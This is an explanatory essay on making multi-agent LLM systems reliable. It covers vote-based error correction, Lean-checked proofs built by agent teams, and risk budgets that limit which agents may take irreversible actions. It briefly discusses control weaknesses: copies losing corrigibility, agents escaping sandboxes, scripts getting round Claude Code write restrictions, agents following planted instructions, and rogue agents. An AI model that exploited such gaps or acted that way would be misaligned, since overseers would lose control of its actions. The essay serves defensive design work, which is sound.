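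## Checking every step: a million-move puzzle and machine-checked proofs

An error can't spread if a check removes it at the step where it arises. When every step is checked, success on a long task depends on the chance that an error gets past the check, which can be far smaller than the agent's own error rate. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* to get a small language model through more than a million steps without a mistake.

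### One agent per move

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on the first peg. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. In earlier tests, where one model wrote out the whole list of moves, success was common up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) and then fell to zero.

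Meyerson and colleagues gave each agent a single move. An ordinary program goes through these steps for every move:

1. It starts several copies of the same model. Each gets the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move.
2. Each copy answers with the next move and the position that results from it.
3. The program discards any answer that is over 750 tokens long or in the wrong format, and asks again.
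4. It counts the other answers as votes, and keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
5. The winning position goes into the prompts for the next move.

The strategy has two rules. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, make the only legal move that does not involve it.

The program discards odd answers instead of repairing them because they are a sign of confusion. About one in a thousand answers shorter than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in ten longer answers. In one long answer, the model overlooked that the smallest disk was on top of disk 2, found three legal moves instead of one, and repeatedly contradicted itself until it reached the 2,048-token limit.

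The model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, which does not reason at length before answering, and k was 3. Meyerson and colleagues chose the model after measuring several models' error rates on a sample of moves and projecting what each would cost for a 95% chance of success. OpenAI's o3-mini made fewer errors and GPT-4.1 nano was cheaper per token, but GPT-4.1 mini was thousands of dollars cheaper for the whole job than the other proprietary models. The full run took at least 3.1 million model calls, nearly all in the first three rounds of voting, and all 1,048,575 moves were right.

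A program started all three million agents in the run, so there was no root agent in the usual sense. Because none of the agents could delegate, the tree could not grow without limit.

### The arithmetic of a lead of k votes

Suppose there are only two possible answers, and each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains r wrong votes, it contains r + k right ones, so its probability is p^(r+k)(1 − p)^r. Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is p^r(1 − p)^(r+k). The first is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. Since this holds for every such pair, the odds that the right answer wins are also (p/(1 − p))^k to 1, and the probability is

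1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At p = 0.99 and k = 3, a wrong answer wins about once in 970,000 decisions. The puzzle has 1,048,575 moves, so that rate would produce about one wrong move on average. The next table gives the chance of getting every move right.

| Lead k | 10% of votes wrong | 1% of votes wrong | 0.1% of votes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 2 | about 0 | about 0 | 35% |
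| 3 | about 0 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | about 0 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 6 | 14% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At p = 0.99, raising k from 3 to 4 takes a third more calls and increases the chance of success from 34% to 99%. Each vote moves the lead towards the right answer by 2p − 1 on average, so a decision takes about k/(2p − 1) votes, which is 3.06 for k = 3 and 4.08 for k = 4.

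The required k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With s steps, the expected number of wrong decisions is about s × ((1 − p)/p)^k. At p = 0.99, raising k by one divides this by 99, so requiring a lead of one more vote allows a task 99 times as long at the same risk. A puzzle with 30 disks takes about a billion moves, and k = 6 would be enough to finish it 99.9% of the time. The total computation is then proportional to s × ln s, which grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

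The calculation assumes that all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. This assumption is the worst case, because the right answer wins more easily when the wrong votes are split among several answers.

### Why the pieces have to be small

Voting works much less well on long answers. An agent that makes 1,000 moves in a row at 99% accuracy gets them all right about once in 23,000 attempts. Wrong lists rarely match each other, so the program would have to collect an enormous number of answers before any list was three votes ahead. Meyerson and colleagues' formula shows that the cost per move rises by a factor of 1/p^(m−1) when each agent makes m moves with accuracy p per move. For 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy, that factor is also about 23,000.

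Splitting the task into small pieces also avoids the problem Zhao and Sinha and colleagues found in long runs, where a growing record of earlier steps made later errors more likely. Here each agent starts with a short, fresh prompt, and the error rate per move hardly changed as the number of disks increased.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The idea is much older than language models. In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann asked how to build a reliable machine from parts that sometimes fail. He proposed making three copies of each computation and passing the results through a component that outputs the majority. That component can fail too. Let a be the chance that each of the three inputs is wrong, independently, and ε the chance that the majority component outputs the opposite of what it should. Schulman (2003) gives the recursion, which simplifies to

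new a = (1 − ε)(3a² − 2a³) + ε(1 − 3a² + 2a³)

The first term is the probability that at least two inputs are wrong and the component works, and the second is the probability that at most one input is wrong but the component fails. With ε = 1%, an error rate of 5% falls to 1.7% after one round, 1.1% after two and about 1.0% after that. With ε = 20%, it rises from 5% to 20%, then 26%, then 30%, and approaches 50%.

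The dividing line is ε = 1/6. To see why, write a as 1/2 − x, so that x is the advantage over a coin flip. The recursion becomes

new x = (1 − 2ε)(3x/2 − 2x³)

When x is small, each round multiplies it by about 1.5(1 − 2ε). This factor plays the same role as the offspring mean in a branching process, and it exceeds one only if ε is below 1/6. At or above 1/6, the advantage shrinks in every round, whatever its size, because the x³ term reduces it further. Sun (2025) extends the analysis to larger majorities, which tolerate more noise. For a five-way majority, the same calculation gives a threshold of 7/30, or about 23%.

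In the puzzle, an ordinary program counted the votes, so ε was practically zero and the error rate could shrink without limit as long as p was above one half. A team in which a language model reads several answers and picks the majority is closer to von Neumann's machine. Its final error rate can't fall below that model's own error rate, however many copies answer. The number of copies also grows quickly. If every input must be computed separately, n rounds take 3ⁿ copies, which form a tree with fan-out 3.

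Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, applied this to trees of delegated copies under the name reliability amplification. He worried less about wrong answers than about a copy that occasionally stops being corrigible, meaning it no longer helps people notice and correct its mistakes. If one such copy can corrupt the whole tree's result, delegation multiplies the risk. With 156 copies that each fail once in a million tasks, the tree fails about once in 6,400 runs. If three copies do every job and the majority decides, a job fails about three times in a trillion and the tree about once in two billion runs.

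This works only if each copy is reliable on every question it might get. On a question that a copy gets right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, and a rule that waits for one answer to lead by three votes is right 23% of the time. Voting makes a model's answers more consistent, even when they are wrong. Christiano treated inputs that reliably cause failure as a separate problem, which he called security amplification.

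### Errors that the voters share

The main objection to voting is that copies of one model tend to be wrong together. Let g be the chance that a run contains an error that all the voters share, and F the chance that it fails for other reasons. The total chance of failure is

g + (1 − g)F

More votes reduce F but don't change g, so the total failure rate can't fall below g. With g = 1% and p = 0.99, the puzzle would fail 2.1% of the time at k = 4 and 1.0% at k = 6, and a larger k wouldn't noticeably help.

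A shared error can occur at any of the million steps, so a 90% chance of a perfect run requires that fewer than one move in ten million have one. Small tests can't establish a rate that low. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 random moves and found none that it got wrong both times, but that result is compatible with a rate of 3 in 10,000, or about 300 such moves in the full puzzle.

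The full run produced shared errors. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on one or two moves at most. Both were wrong considerably more often when the program accepted long answers and repaired their format. Discarding those answers removed some of the extra double errors.

Move 10,241 took 18 votes to decide. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from the bottom up, and in the two wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model read one list from the wrong end. It mistook disk 14 for the top disk of a peg where the top disk was disk 2, and moved disk 13 there. The two answers happened to record the new position differently, so the program counted them as separate candidates. If they had used the same notation, all those votes would have gone to one wrong answer.

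Meyerson and colleagues suggest rephrasing the prompt between votes and using a more varied set of agents. For this particular mistake, a few lines of code that check the rules would be simpler. They would have rejected both wrong answers without a vote, because disk 13 can't legally go on disk 2.

### Somebody already knew the split

The experiment also provides little evidence about tasks that nobody knows how to divide. Every agent received the correct strategy in its prompt, and a short program could have solved the puzzle, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They wanted to test only whether models can carry out a plan they are given.

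A wrong plan is a clear example of a shared error. The two rules in the prompt work only for an even number of disks. With 21 disks, they would build the tower on the middle peg, leaving the puzzle unsolved even though every move was legal and the votes agreed.

In a smaller experiment, the agents chose the split themselves. They multiplied large numbers by repeatedly dividing a problem into two simpler ones, to a fixed depth, while other agents voted on the proposed splits and the combined results. As k increased, accuracy rose to 100% on five-digit numbers and 95% on six-digit numbers. But there are well-known ways to divide up multiplication. Voting on splits also requires most proposals to be good, which is harder to count on when the task is to design a program or plan a research project.

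### A proof as a tree of checked statements

Mathematical proofs allow a much stronger check than voting. Lean is a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. It accepts practically no wrong proofs, so agents can retry any number of times without raising the risk of a false result.

In August 2026, Anthropic used dozens of Claude agents to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published the first proof in 1995. The agents took 11 days and used about six billion output tokens. Their proof has 29,511 theorems and 13 million lines of Lean. Without checking, and if every theorem was necessary, the error rate per theorem would have had to be below 1 in 280,000 for the proof to have a 90% chance of being correct.

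The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a group at Columbia University, describes as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. Strictly it is a graph, since several proofs can use the same statement. An agent that can't prove a theorem directly splits it in the following way:

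1. It posts the smaller statements that it would need.
2. It proves the theorem on the assumption that those statements are true, and Lean checks this proof.
3. Any agent can now take up one of the smaller statements, and prove it or split it again.
4. When all the smaller statements have proofs, the platform marks the theorem as proved.

In ordinary delegation, as Nicolini models it, a task can fail because the parts don't add up to the whole or because the parent merges them badly. Step 2 addresses this by requiring the parent to show that the parts are sufficient, and how they fit together, before anyone works on them. An agent that forgot a necessary part would find out at once.

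The parts can still be false. A false statement can't be proved, so it can't lead to a false theorem, but agents can waste days on it. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents therefore usually reviewed a statement before any agent tried to prove it. The reviews sometimes missed errors. On the last day, one agent approved a lemma after arguing that a certain case was fine, but another computed that case and found a counterexample. On the ninth day, the agents found a false statement, corrected it, and had the whole branch proved less than three hours later. Humans contributed only the one-line statement of the theorem, occasional comments on priorities and some encouragement.

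Checking each step separately doesn't verify the whole proof. If one agent proves A from B and another proves B from A, both proofs are valid, but neither A nor B has been established. So when the platform marked the theorem as proved, one agent told the team to call it "pending the independent re-check". The next morning Anthropic recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform. A day later it built them as one project, which would have failed if any proof had been missing.

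### A thousand agents and sixty statements

Anthropic later repeated the proof with 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that the team finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens, and produced a proof a seventh as long. The team worked without Prove2Me or a researcher directing it.

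The team was a lead and 999 helpers, a tree with fan-out 999 and depth 1 that the researchers fixed in advance. Each agent had its own virtual machine without internet access. When 100 agents had shared a single machine, more than half of the runs had run out of memory, disk space or processing power. The agents claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database that can handle many agents writing at once. As with the lock in Khan's budget test, this matters because two helpers that see the same unclaimed task might otherwise both take it. Finished proofs went to a shared main branch, where a grader checked them.

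The improvement over the August run doesn't show that a thousand agents are better than dozens, because the model was also newer and the team started with much more help. It received the theorem and 59 intermediate milestones as statements to prove, the definitions they use, a one-sentence outline of the proof, and 47 lemmas proved in August. The lead still had to divide the work between milestones, but the hardest part of the split came from people and the earlier run.

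The August agents also followed a published proof. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician with a five-year grant for the same project thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

### When the known split is wrong

Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, took on a larger proof, the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof fills about 15,000 pages by roughly 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

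The agents began with a blueprint drawn from the published literature. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the blueprint had 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) states that Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks proofs, verified every logical step.

Most of the problems in the published argument were misprints, errors in tables or missing conditions, but Axiom counts 34 deviations that were more serious. The worst concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. 虎嗅网 traces that problem to a claim in a 1986 proof that fails for one group. The project proved a new theorem to close the gap, with help from two of the field's experts.

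A checker differs most from a vote when the voters share an error. The agents in the puzzle would have followed a faulty strategy to the end, but in the proof project the faulty step had no valid proof, so work couldn't go on until someone found another route. Experts who trusted the 1986 argument gave it no independent support, just as voters who share an error give each other none.

### What a proof checker can't catch

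Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement as written, but not that the statement is the one people intended. If somebody typed the condition in Fermat's Last Theorem as "n greater than 2 and less than 2", no n would satisfy it, and Lean would accept a one-line proof.

For Fermat's theorem this danger is small, because the statement is one line of elementary arithmetic. A separate tool confirmed that it matches a reference version, and the project also derived the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Mistaken definitions in the middle of the proof can't weaken a final statement that doesn't mention them. The classification is harder to vet, since its statement depends on definitions of several infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. If a definition left out a group that belongs on the list, the theorem would be false and the proof would fail. But a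 definition that was too broad would make the theorem weaker than intended, and Lean would still accept the proof, so a person has to read the definitions to rule this out.

Unproved assumptions are another gap. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) stated the classification theorem in Lean long before there was a formal proof, using an extra axiom that can stand in for any proof. That was a sensible way to state a theorem, but with this axiom Lean would accept any claim. The final build of the Fermat proof would therefore fail if the proof used any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones.

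The checker can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bogus proof, a few lines long, that appeared as checked in Lean 4.33.1. The bug affected all earlier stable versions too, including those Anthropic used. But Anthropic's proof also passed nanoda, a kernel written independently in another programming language. Nanoda is unlikely to have the same bug, so using both checkers guards against errors that running Lean twice would not catch.

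A checker also doesn't measure progress. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public attempt on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. After about 20 hours, the agents had 457 lemmas that Lean accepted, but no sign that they were closer to an answer. For Fermat and the classification, people had already found a route to a proof, even if part of it needed repair. Without such a route, agents can add proven but useless statements to the tree indefinitely.

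Finally, Lean accepts proofs that duplicate other work. The August agents proved each theorem in isolation, which let many of them work at once without interfering with each other but kept them from sharing what they had built. As a result, about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are copies of material found elsewhere in the project, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. When Anthropic moved the proof to a newer version of Lean, 5,672 of the 29,511 proof files needed individual repairs.

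## Rationing the right to act instead of the number of agents

The proof checker Lean rejects wrong proofs before they do any damage, so an agent can safely keep trying. Nobody has a comparable check for bank transfers or software releases, where one wrong attempt may be irreversible. For such actions, an operator can let agents multiply freely but limit how often they may act. Progressive Risk Vesting, a scheme proposed by a single researcher in September 2026, uses a risk budget to set this limit.

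### Two trees in one run

The scheme separates creating an agent from giving it authority, which is permission to take an action that can't be undone. Every agent starts in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't cause the harm in question, and the operator decides which actions require authority. A coding agent can edit and test a copy of a program in the sandbox, but it needs authority to read passwords or deploy the result. A banking agent can draft a transfer but needs authority to send it.

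A run therefore contains a large tree of all agents, which costs computing power, and a smaller tree of agents with authority, which carries the risk. If an agent with authority starts m sub-agents on average, and each of them receives authority with probability s, the authority reproduction number is

R = m × s

The authority tree is again subcritical only if each agent with authority passes it to fewer than one sub-agent on average. If each agent creates three sub-agents, fewer than a third of them can receive authority on average.

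In some current setups, s is close to one. Claude Code's bypassPermissions mode approves almost every action without asking, and sub-agents inherit it from the main session. Anthropic warns that this gives them "full, autonomous system access". With fan-out 5 and depth 3, all 156 agents would have authority to act. If instead four of every five sub-agents are the built-in Explore type, which Anthropic limits to read-only tools, and these start no sub-agents, then R is one and only four agents in the tree can change files.

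### How harm grows with the authority tree

Let p be the chance that one agent with authority causes harm, independently of the others, and h the chance that the whole run causes none. The earlier equation for the reliability of a random tree applies here too, with harm in place of error:

h = (1 − p) × ψ(h)

Here ψ is the generating function for the number of sub-agents that receive authority. If the equation has several solutions, the largest is the right one.

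If the number of sub-agents follows a Poisson distribution with mean m, the number with authority is also Poisson, with mean R, and ψ(h) = e^(R(h − 1)). Writing x = 1 − h for the chance of harm gives

1 − x = (1 − p)e^(−Rx)

When p and x are small, we can replace e^(−Rx) by 1 − Rx + R²x²/2 and drop the tiny terms, which leaves

p ≈ (1 − R)x + R²x²/2

Below the threshold, the first term dominates, so x ≈ p/(1 − R), which is the risk per agent times the average number of agents with authority. At R = 1 the first term vanishes and x ≈ √(2p). Above the threshold, the approximation no longer applies because some authority trees never stop. Harm is certain in an endless tree, however small p is, so the chance of harm is at least the chance that the tree never stops.

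| Risk per agent p | Chance of harm, R = 0.6 | R = 1 | R = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.23% | 9.68% | 51.86% |
| 0.05% | 0.12% | 3.1% | 51.2% |
| 0.001% | 0.0025% | 0.45% | 51.10% |

Each agent is 500 times safer in the bottom row than in the top row. The chance of harm falls by a factor of about 490 at R = 0.6 and 22 at R = 1, but hardly falls at all at R = 1.4.

The chance of harm has a floor of 51% only if the tree can grow without end. With a depth cap of 3, the chance of harm at R = 1.4 and p = 0.5% is about 3.4%. At p = 0.001% it is below 0.01%, and a harmful action would become likely only once the tree averaged about 100,000 agents, which would take about 30 levels. The threshold therefore matters mainly for runs with no limit on depth or total size, and much less for Claude Code's default of three levels.

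### The gate

Progressive Risk Vesting puts a gate between the sandbox and the outside world. The root starts with a risk budget, and its branches can hold parts of it, much like Khan's money budgets that agents can divide but not copy. Each request for authority goes through these steps:

1. The gate records the agent, its position in the tree, and the exact action, so that the agent can't change the request later.
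2. Fixed rules reject forbidden actions and destinations, or send the request to a person who can narrow it.
3. The gate computes an upper bound on the chance that the action does harm, given everything that has happened in the run so far.
4. If the bound exceeds what is left of the branch's budget, the gate refuses or asks for a narrower request.
5. Otherwise, it subtracts the bound from the budget and allows the action once.

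Suppose the budget is 1% and two actions have used 0.2% and 0.5%, leaving 0.3%. The gate would reject a release to all customers with a bound of 0.4% but allow a release to a small test group with a bound of 0.1%. If a person approves a request, it goes through the gate again as a new request and still uses budget, as does a retry.

The gate does not restore the risk budget spent on an action, even if the action turned out well. If it did, an agent with a 1% budget could take a hundred actions in a row with a 1% risk each, and the chance of at least one harmful action would be 63%.

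### Why the total stays within the budget

Let Hᵢ be the event that the i-th approved action does harm, aᵢ the gate's charge for it, and δ the whole budget. The chance of any harm is at most the sum of the separate chances:

P(any harm) ≤ P(H₁) + P(H₂) + P(H₃) + …

Each P(Hᵢ) is an average over everything that could have happened before action i. In each of those histories, the chance of harm is at most aᵢ, so P(Hᵢ) is at most the average of aᵢ. (If a run ends before its i-th action, aᵢ is zero.) Therefore

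P(any harm) ≤ average of (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …) ≤ δ

The last step holds because the gate keeps the total of the charges in every run at or below δ. No step requires independence, so the agents can share a model or a faulty tool, and an agent can base its next request on how the previous one turned out.

Correlated failures can make the budget stricter than necessary. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, analysed public test records in which agents working on different tasks met the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of them took the same external action. If a shared document has a 1% chance of containing such an instruction, each agent that acts on the document has a 0.84% risk of doing harm. The gate would deduct 8.4% from the budget for ten agents, although the chance that any of them does harm is at most 1%. But if the instruction is there, about eight of the ten will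 do harm at once, and the budget doesn't limit the total damage because it only limits the chance that something goes wrong.

### When a parent picks the riskier branches

The proof needs a bound that holds for the action an agent actually requests, after all the choices that led to the request, and not just for the average branch.

Suppose that one candidate solution in ten takes a shortcut that does harm 10% of the time, and that the others are harmless. The average risk is 1%, so the gate deducts 1% from the budget for each action. But the shortcuts look better, and the parent picks one whenever it can. With five candidates, the chance that at least one takes the shortcut is 41%, so the selected action has a risk of 4.1%. With 14 candidates, the risk is 7.7%. A budget of 5% would allow five actions, and if each were chosen from 14 candidates, the chance that at least one does harm would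 be about a third.

Averages can also mislead over time. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies how many failed attempts in tests are enough to conclude that an agent will rarely complete a dangerous task. In one example, a hidden factor determines whether the agent can do both steps of a task or neither. If the factor is present in 1% of runs, separate tests of the two steps each give a success rate of 1%. The agent also completes the whole task in 1% of runs, because the second step always succeeds after the first, but multiplying the two rates gives one run in 10,000. The paper's results therefore require a limit that holds after every possible history, as the gate does.

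### Where a valid bound could come from

The largest gap in Progressive Risk Vesting is that it includes no method for finding the bounds it relies on. The simplest method is testing. If an action does no harm in 299 independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its risk is below 1%, because an action with a 1% risk would pass that many tests only 5% of the time. A bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. But 95% confidence is too low for a total risk budget of 1%, because the 5% chance of a misleading test record adds to the risk of the run. At 99.9% confidence, the 0.1% bound takes about 6,900 tests.

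The tests also have to match what happens in use. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a dangerous four-step task where the agent has failed ten tests of each step, and they want 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task is at most 1%. These test results justify allowing 169 single-step attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only ten if the agent keeps its progress. Trees of agents often resemble the second case, since a parent can keep the parts that worked and delegate the failed one again. The result also assumes that the agent is never more capable in use than in the tests, which the tests can't confirm.

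Some statistical methods don't provide the guarantee the gate needs. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) bounds the average risk of all the outputs released so far, and the bound holds at every moment of a run. The margin of error on that average shrinks roughly like 1/√N over N outputs, so the margin on the total grows roughly like √N and eventually exceeds any fixed budget.

Ordinary risk estimates are too low about half the time, even when they are right on average. In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that took 20 actions per run, with a similar ledger for expected harm (the chance of an error times its severity). The true risk was higher than the estimate for 54% of the actions taken without a check. The estimation errors largely cancelled, and the harm from these actions exceeded the budget by only 2% or 10%, depending on the budget's size. But the ledger excluded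 actions that had gone through some check, and those caused about half of all harm. The simulation also had no parent that favoured the riskier branches, so the estimation errors were more likely to cancel than in the shortcut example.

### Charging for actions instead of candidates

A system could deduct from its risk budget whenever it creates a sub-agent, or only when it gives a sub-agent authority to act. The second rule can't be worse if both deduct the same amount per agent and the first never restores what it deducts. Agents with authority are a subset of the agents created, so any plan that fits the budget under the first rule also fits under the second.

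A simulation measured the difference. In each of 200,000 episodes, a parent started n sandboxed candidates, whose quality varied between 0 and 1 and averaged 0.5. The parent saw each candidate's quality with random error and gave authority to the one that looked best. Its net utility was that candidate's true quality minus 0.004 per candidate for computing. The risk budget was 0.05 and each charge was 0.01.

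| Rule | Best number of candidates | Quality of the chosen one | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge at creation | 5 | 0.717 | 0.697 |
| Charge at activation | 14 | 0.793 | 0.737 |

Net utility rose by 5.75%. The author used half of the episodes to find the best number of candidates and the other half to measure the gain, so that choice doesn't inflate the figure. The gain depends on the budget, because charging at creation allows 0.05/0.01 = 5 candidates. With a budget of 0.14, both rules would have allowed 14 and the gain would have been zero. Refunds for discarded candidates would also have reduced the gain if the parent had tried candidates in batches.

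The simulation assumes that the risk of the chosen action stays at 0.01 however many candidates there are. In the shortcut example, going from 5 to 14 candidates nearly doubled the risk. A wider search gives the parent more chances to find a good solution, but also a dangerous one that looks good.

The scheme also relies more on the sandbox, because agents inside it don't count against the risk budget. If each agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting out and doing harm, the chance that at least one of 10,000 agents does so is about 10%, ten times a budget of 1%. Some barriers are also weaker than they look. In Claude Code, a rule against writing to a directory stops Claude's file tools and many shell commands. But Anthropic notes that a script that Claude runs can still write there, and recommends having the operating system enforce the restriction instead. Even a perfect sandbox doesn't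 limit the number of agents, so the operator still needs a separate lifetime budget for computing.

### A price for authority

A budget that serves requests in order of arrival may run out before the most valuable request arrives, and it can even increase harm. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, software decided for each action whether to run it directly, verify it, try it in a sandbox or ask a person. Adding a risk budget for the whole run raised the share of runs with severe side effects from 7.0% to 11.8%, with the same amount of computing. Once the budget was used up, the software used its checks on whatever actions came next, which were often harmless.

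Progressive Risk Vesting has a rule for choosing among grants of authority. It sets a price λ on risk, equal to the extra value that a slightly larger risk budget would bring, and a similar price on computing. Each agent then chooses the fan-out that maximises

value − λ × risk − (computing price) × computing

where the value includes what the sub-agents are likely to achieve later. If each further sub-agent adds less value per unit of risk than the one before, the agent should stop adding when that ratio falls below λ.

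Suppose two agents can each give authority to up to four sub-agents. Every grant uses 0.1% of risk, the remaining budget is 0.5%, and the grants have these values after computing costs:

| Grant | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| First | $50 | $40 |
| Second | $30 | $15 |
| Third | $12 | $8 |
| Fourth | $4 | $2 |

The five best grants are worth $147. At any price between $8 and $12 per 0.1% of risk, the agents take exactly these five, three for A and two for B, without needing to know about each other. If B asked first and took all four of its grants, A would get only one, and the total value would be $115.

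To set the price, the operator has to estimate how valuable and how risky each kind of sub-agent is, and how many further sub-agents it will start. The rule also applies only to subcritical authority trees. The rule keeps the average charge per run within the budget, but a single run can exceed the budget, so the gate still has to enforce the limit in each run.

### How authority passes down a chain

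In Progressive Risk Vesting, an agent either receives authority for an action or doesn't. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026) makes authority a matter of degree. The delegation degree α runs from 0, where a sub-agent only makes recommendations, to 1, where it acts without review. In between, the system blends the sub-agent's action with a standard one, such as dividing money equally among investments. A neural network learns how much weight to give safety in each situation, and a delegation policy then chooses the sub-agent and the degree. In Sun's medical example, a degree above 0.7 counts as unsafe if the patient is severely ill.

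The degrees multiply down a chain of agents. With three sub-agents in a row and a degree of 0.8 each time, the last one has 0.8³ = 51% of the responsibility for the final decision, the second has 0.8² × 0.2 = 13%, and the first has 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%. These shares add up to 80%, and the root has the remaining 20%. Sun leaves the root out of the sum and incorrectly states that the sub-agents' shares always add up to one.

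Authority thus shrinks along each chain, but the formula doesn't limit the number of chains, so a parent could give five sub-agents a degree of 0.8 each. Sun's safety limit also applies to each decision, not to the whole run. If the limit allows each decision a 5% chance of being unsafe, a run with 20 independent decisions could have a 64% chance of at least one unsafe decision. To keep that chance below 5%, the limit per decision would have to be about 0.25%.

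Sun has published no experimental results for the method. By its main theorem, more weight on safety leads to safer delegation, but one of the assumptions is that more weight on safety leads to fewer unsafe decisions, which is almost the same statement.

In an older approach, no agent can give a sub-agent more authority than it has itself. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that if every agent can pass on only permissions it has, with all their conditions, no descendant can do anything the root was not allowed to do. Claude Code partly follows this principle. If the main session is in plan mode, where a person or a classifier reviews changes, its sub-agents stay in plan mode regardless of their own settings. But if the main session is in the default mode, a user can define a sub-agent that edits files without asking, which gives it more freedom than its parent.

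### Individual limits that don't add up

Even if no agent exceeds its own permissions, a group of agents can do far more damage than the operator would accept. Mohammadi simulated 50 purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000, for a company willing to risk $250,000 in total. When a supplier announced a price rise, many of them decided to buy at once. Every order passed its own check, but the company's losses exceeded the limit in all 300 simulated runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With a thousand agents the factor was 48.

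Mohammadi's remedy resembles the risk gate but limits money instead of probability. Before each order, software outside the agents' control reserves an amount that the order's loss would exceed only 5% of the time. It refuses the order if the total would pass the limit for the agent, its project or the whole company. Losses stayed within the limit in every run and averaged about half of it. Stopping all agents once losses reached the limit worked less well, and losses reached 2.2 times the limit when there was a delay in noticing them.

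The shared budget let through only 14% of the orders in the rush, and once it was used up, ordinary orders had to wait until it was refilled. When one project's agents went rogue, another project could complete 89% of its work if each project had its own budget, compared with 48% under the shared budget.

The protection depends on the charges, as it does in Progressive Risk Vesting. When Mohammadi halved the charges, 32% of runs exceeded the limit. When the price rise also made it harder to recover money from cancelled orders, 59% exceeded it, although the ledger showed no problem.

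Charges of this kind can fail to limit risk even when actions are unrelated. An action with a 4% chance of losing $1 million has a charge of zero, because it loses nothing at least 95% of the time. The software would allow any number of these actions, though ten independent ones have a 34% chance of at least one loss. Mohammadi acknowledges that, under this measure, the combined risk of several actions can exceed the sum of their separate risks, and suggests using the average loss in the worst cases instead. For this action, the average over the worst 5% of cases is $800,000, so the software would refuse the first one.
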